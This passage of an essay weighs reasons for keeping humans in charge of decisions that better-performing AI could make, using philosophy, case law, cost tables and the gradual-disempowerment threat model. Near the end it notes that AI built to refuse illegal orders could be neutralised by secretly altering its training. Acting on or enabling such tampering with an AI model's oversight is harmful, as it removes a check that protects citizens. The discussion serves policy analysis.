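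This exception protects a patient who refuses the treatment that software recommends. It gives much less support to a doctor who overrules the software about somebody else's treatment, because the decision shapes the patient's life. Officials who approve benefits, judges who pass sentence and bankers who refuse loans also decide about other people. On Raz's test, a superior machine would often have a better claim to make those decisions than they do.

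One could extend the exception to whole communities, because a town may value making its own laws much as a person values choosing a career. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that Raz's main condition doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. If he is right, citizens could have reason to obey their own imperfect laws even when a machine would write better ones. But this is a reason for citizens to control the law, not for an official to check each application of it.

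### Decisions nobody can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's problem about rule by experts to *algocracy*, or government by algorithm. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that complicated algorithms can prevent both even while they improve the results. He considered several remedies, including human review and technology that would help people keep up with the algorithms, but doubted that any would be enough.

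*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that even a correct decision looks arbitrary to the public if nobody can justify it. The paper argues that government by algorithm becomes "governance by no one" unless decisions come with reasons, an identifiable author and a real chance of reconsideration.

Suppose a system that is right more often than a parole board refuses a prisoner parole. If he could see the true reason, such as three missed appointments, he could check it and respond, and much of the objection from opacity would no longer apply. The demand for comprehensible reasons is therefore partly a "not yet" argument, because people can't yet rely on models' explanations of their own answers. People can be opaque too. The judges influenced by sympathy in the war crimes experiment would be unlikely to have given it as a legal reason.

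The demand for participation lasts longer. The prisoner may want someone to listen to him, and citizens may want a say in the parole rules. A government could meet the first demand with a hearing and the second with a vote in parliament. Neither the hearing nor the vote requires an official to approve decisions the prisoner is content with.

### Somebody to answer for it

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. People normally deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. A machine that learns may do things that its maker couldn't foresee and its operator couldn't prevent, so it seems unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow applied this to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, the programmer and the commander might both be blameless, and nobody can punish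 a machine that can't suffer. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), theorists introduced the idea of meaningful human control to bridge such gaps.

More accurate machines would cause fewer wrongful deaths, but nobody could be held responsible for those they did cause. Taken strictly, Sparrow's argument therefore implies that 30 wrongful deaths with someone to blame for each are better than 10 with nobody to blame, which few of the potential victims would accept.

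One reply is that the law can make somebody pay without blaming them. In many places, a dog's owner must compensate a postman the dog bites, even if it had never bitten anyone before. Legislators could treat the makers or owners of AI the same way. If each use of a system had a one-in-100,000 chance of doing €500,000 of damage, the expected cost would be €5 a use. The maker could add this to the price, and would save money by making the system safer.

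In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Charlotte Tschider proposes a shift of this kind, from the person in the loop to the people outside it who create the product. She finds that current law makes this difficult because contracts limit the makers' liability and it is often unclear where a fault began. As a result, injured people are less likely to receive compensation. Legislators could address both problems without putting anyone in the loop.

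If a bereaved family wants somebody to admit doing wrong, compensation won't satisfy them. But a reviewer can honestly admit this only if they could have prevented the harm. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use two terms for reviewers who couldn't have prevented it. A "liability sponge" is a person who absorbs legal and moral blame. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people behind it, as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

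Their example is the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship's navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this switched off safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman saw the mistake. The Navy blamed the captain and charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

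A captain has authority over a ship, so he may have deserved some of the blame. But if the Navy had examined only his conduct, it would have had no reason to change the type size. Accountability is a good reason for human authority even over a superior machine, but it has to fall on people who can change how the system works. Those people are often designers, buyers and ministers, and they are less likely to fix a fault if a reviewer takes the blame for them.

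### Nine jobs for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers put people in the loop without deciding what those people are for. The usual mistake is to notice that software lacks context, add a person who has it, and expect to get the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", such as the one Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. But adding people to the loop also changes their work, which can become, for instance, the long spells of watching that Fitts and colleagues warned about.

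They list nine roles that a lawmaker might have in mind. The last column below applies this section's test to each of them.

| Role | What the person does | Must the person be better than the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors and bias, or adapts a decision to unusual circumstances | Yes, at least in the cases they change |
| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | Only better than the broken machine |
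| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | No, if the machine's real reasons are available to them |
| Dignitary | Shows respect for the person affected | No |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | No, but they need real control over it |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | No |
| Friction | Slows the system down | No, being slower is the point |
| Warm body | Keeps a job | No |
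| Interface | Connects the system to its users | Only at dealing with people |

Correcting errors is the role that most clearly requires the person to be more capable than the machine, and it can be well worth having while that remains true. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages, at first without anyone checking. An audit found that 93 per cent of the unchecked accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate, but few people would want to keep the software and remove the reviewers.

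A backup driver or pilot doesn't have to outperform a working machine, but does have to keep in practice, and the machine would have done the practice runs better. Requiring human approval can also be useful because it slows things down, when speed is itself the danger. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a person to approve each high-frequency trade, so that trading firms couldn't act in thousandths of a second. But a timer could cause the same delay, just as a waiting period slows an AI company without anyone approving its work.

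The people who hold the jobs may openly defend the warm-body role, even though it sounds cynical. According to the Social Science Research Council (2026), American unions regard laws that require a human in the loop as vital protection against job losses, and a growing number of industry-specific bills include such requirements. A legislator who votes for one to protect jobs should be ready to say so, because a law meant to protect jobs needs different evidence from one meant to protect patients.

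The stand-in role is the most worrying, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop now fill it. *Strange Loops* (2019), by Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, distinguishes apparent human involvement from actual involvement. Designers added a shutter click to digital cameras, which may have no shutter, because people expected to hear one. A company can add a person to an automated decision for much the same reason. *Strange Loops* describes such a person as "an ornamental aspect of the system's interface", a passage that Crootof and colleagues quote. Companies can also do the reverse and present a service as automatic while hidden workers make the decisions.

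A person who has no influence over a decision can still change how people feel about it. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people regarded legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. A company could therefore make its decisions look more legitimate by adding a person to explain them, even if the explanations are invented. This is a particular danger for roles that don't require the person to be more capable than the AI. Counting errors can show whether someone is good at correcting them, but it is much harder to measure whether a person has shown respect or given the true reason for a decision.

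### People who can refuse

If a president personally commanded an army of robots, a human would be in charge of the machines, but hardly anyone would find this reassuring. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with how many people a ruler needs. Governments have depended on citizens to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. This gives citizens influence even where they have no vote. A dictator's police can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising, so harming too many of their families is dangerous for the dictator.

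A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens, because it needs little tax from them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect, while automated police and soldiers would replace people who might refuse orders. Companies also depend on people. Pay for work accounts for about 60 per cent of the American economy, and workers can strike or change employers. If AI does the work, they lose that leverage and much of the money they spend as customers.

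Suppose an illegal order needs 200 officials to carry it out, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it to the press. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.98 to the power 200, or about 2 per cent. If software that never leaks replaces all but five of the officials, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. The officials limit the ruler's power because there are many of them, each with a separate conscience, even if their judgement is worse on average than the software's. This reason for keeping humans in charge therefore still holds when machines have better judgement. It even becomes more important, because a better machine gives the ruler more reason to replace people.

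Unlike most of the other reasons, this one supports having many people directly involved in decisions, at least in the police, the army and the parts of government that use force. The concern is whether a ruler could arrest opponents or cancel an election without the cooperation of thousands of people, so human approval matters little for decisions such as the timetable for rubbish collection.

A law that requires human police officers would preserve this check only imperfectly. A government has to listen to officers it needs, but if it keeps them only because the law requires it, it can try to repeal the law. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to work against such laws, because countries and companies that hand more decisions to AI would outperform those that don't.

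The philosopher and sociologist Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but leaves out feedback that would slow it down, such as resistance. People who expect to lose their influence may organise, strike or vote against it well before it happens. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and opinion, which would make coordination harder. Jedlička's point is still a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly. It is less of a reason to stop worrying, because people resist most effectively while others still need their work.

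Another objection is that human soldiers and officials have carried out many atrocities. Fear and propaganda affect them all at once, so their refusals are far from independent. In the leak example, if all 200 officials fear the same secret police, the order may well stay secret. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have done terrible things with human staff, but they claim that reliance on people has limited how bad such regimes become and how long they last.

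The most direct alternative is to build the refusal into the machines. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, the researcher Tom Davidson proposes AI systems that follow the law, not simply the orders of a president or chief executive, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. An army of such systems might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts would, but its refusals would all depend on the same training. Anyone who could secretly alter that training could stop all the systems from refusing at once, while a general who wants obedient soldiers has to persuade or threaten many people. Using several suppliers and outside inspections would reduce the danger, though citizens would then be relying on the inspectors to refuse.

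### What human authority costs

If the machine really is better, overruling it makes the result worse for somebody, on average. In KMWorld's *Humans in Loops, Flows, and Dialogues*, David Weinberger writes that we certainly don't want a human in the loop who makes a system less accurate. In medicine or policing, people can die from the worse decisions, though defenders of human authority often speak as if only some efficiency were lost. Those who die may care very little about the principle that justified the arrangement. A defender who thinks the principle is worth the harm should be able to say what the harm is and who suffers it.

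In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a health service uses software to decide which of 100,000 patients with a worrying symptom get an urgent scan. Of these patients, 5,000 have cancer. The software refers 98 per cent of them and misses the other 100. An urgent scan would have saved the life of one in ten missed patients. The health service is considering three forms of human authority.

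If doctors must approve every case, they spend six minutes on each file, or 10,000 hours in total. They catch 40 per cent of the 100 patients whom the software missed, but wrongly cancel 3 per cent of its 4,900 correct referrals, which is 147. Missed cancers therefore rise from 100 to 207, which leads to about 11 more deaths a year.

*Appeal on request.* Any patient who is refused a scan can ask a doctor to spend half an hour reconsidering. Half of the 100 missed patients ask, and the doctors find the cancer in 60 per cent of them, so 70 are still missed. If 4,250 patients without cancer also appeal, the 4,300 appeals take 2,150 hours. An appeal can't cancel a correct referral, because patients appeal only against refusals.

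A public body sets the software's targets, compares its decisions with later diagnoses, and can suspend its licence, but nobody reviews individual patients. In a normal year, this arrangement leaves the number of missed cancers at 100.

But the software won't always work normally. Suppose a faulty update makes it miss 10 per cent of cancers, or 500 a year, and the doctors behave as before. The public body notices after three months and restores the old version.

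| Arrangement | Missed cancers, normal year | Missed cancers, year of the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100 | 500 |
| Approval of every case | 207 | 435 |
| Appeal on request | 70 | 350 |
| Control over goals and licence | 100 | 200 |
| Appeal and licence control together | 70 | 140 |

Approval of every case prevents 65 missed cancers in the bad year but causes 107 more in each normal year, so it would be better than the software alone only if more than about 62 per cent of years were bad. A defender could change the result by assuming better doctors. If the doctors cancelled only 0.5 per cent of correct referrals, approval would leave about 85 missed cancers in a normal year. But that defence would rely on the doctors' ability to correct errors, which is a claim about capability.

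Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, consider having people review AI decisions only on appeal, as higher courts do. The weakness, as with benefit decisions, is that appeals help only those who make them. Suppose half of the 100 missed patients are well off and half are poor, and 80 per cent of the well-off patients appeal but only 20 per cent of the poor ones. The total number of appeals is unchanged, but 26 well-off patients and 44 poor ones remain undiagnosed. The health service could narrow this difference by having a nurse phone patients who seldom appeal. Requiring a person to approve every case would avoid the inequality, but far more cancers would be missed in total.

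Licence control lets people make a decision that no doctor could make while reviewing a single file. Suppose the software could find 50 more cancers if it sent 5,000 more healthy people for urgent scans. Someone has to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth 100 needless scans, which cause anxiety and delay other patients. That choice raises Estlund's question again, because experts on cancer aren't automatically entitled to make it for everyone.

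*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines whether the public should set an AI's goals even if experts would set them better. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for this is that experts would be coercing people illegitimately if they set the goals. The argument works only if choosing an AI's goals can coerce its users, if that coercion would be illegitimate, and if a democratic decision would justify it when an expert one couldn't. Patients who depend on a single public health service can more plausibly claim that they are being coerced than people who can switch to another chatbot.

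Even control over the licence does some harm if the machine is better at everything, including setting its own targets. Suppose the public body spends three months checking an update that would have cut missed cancers from 100 a year to 50. The delay leads to about 12 more missed cancers and probably one death. That is far less harm than 11 deaths every year, and the check protects patients against faulty updates, but a patient who dies because of the delay is still harmed for the sake of everyone else's safety.

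The harm from keeping humans in charge is fairer if the people who bear it choose it. Letting patients ask for a doctor to approve the software's decision, and accept the higher risk, also respects the autonomy that Raz's exception protects. This doesn't work when the reason for human authority is to keep power dispersed, because individuals can't each choose whether their country has human police. Suppose that 200 more people die each year with human police than would with better machines, but that human police reduce the yearly chance of a dictatorship that would kill a million people. A reduction of one in 1,000 would save 1,000 lives a year on average, but a reduction of one in 10,000 would save only 100, and the machines would be better. No one knows how to estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten.

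That uncertainty may justify keeping people in the riot police, since a country that gives up this check on a dictator may not get it back. But it is a poor reason to have doctors approve every scan, because 11 people a year would die as a result and the requirement would hardly restrain a dictator.
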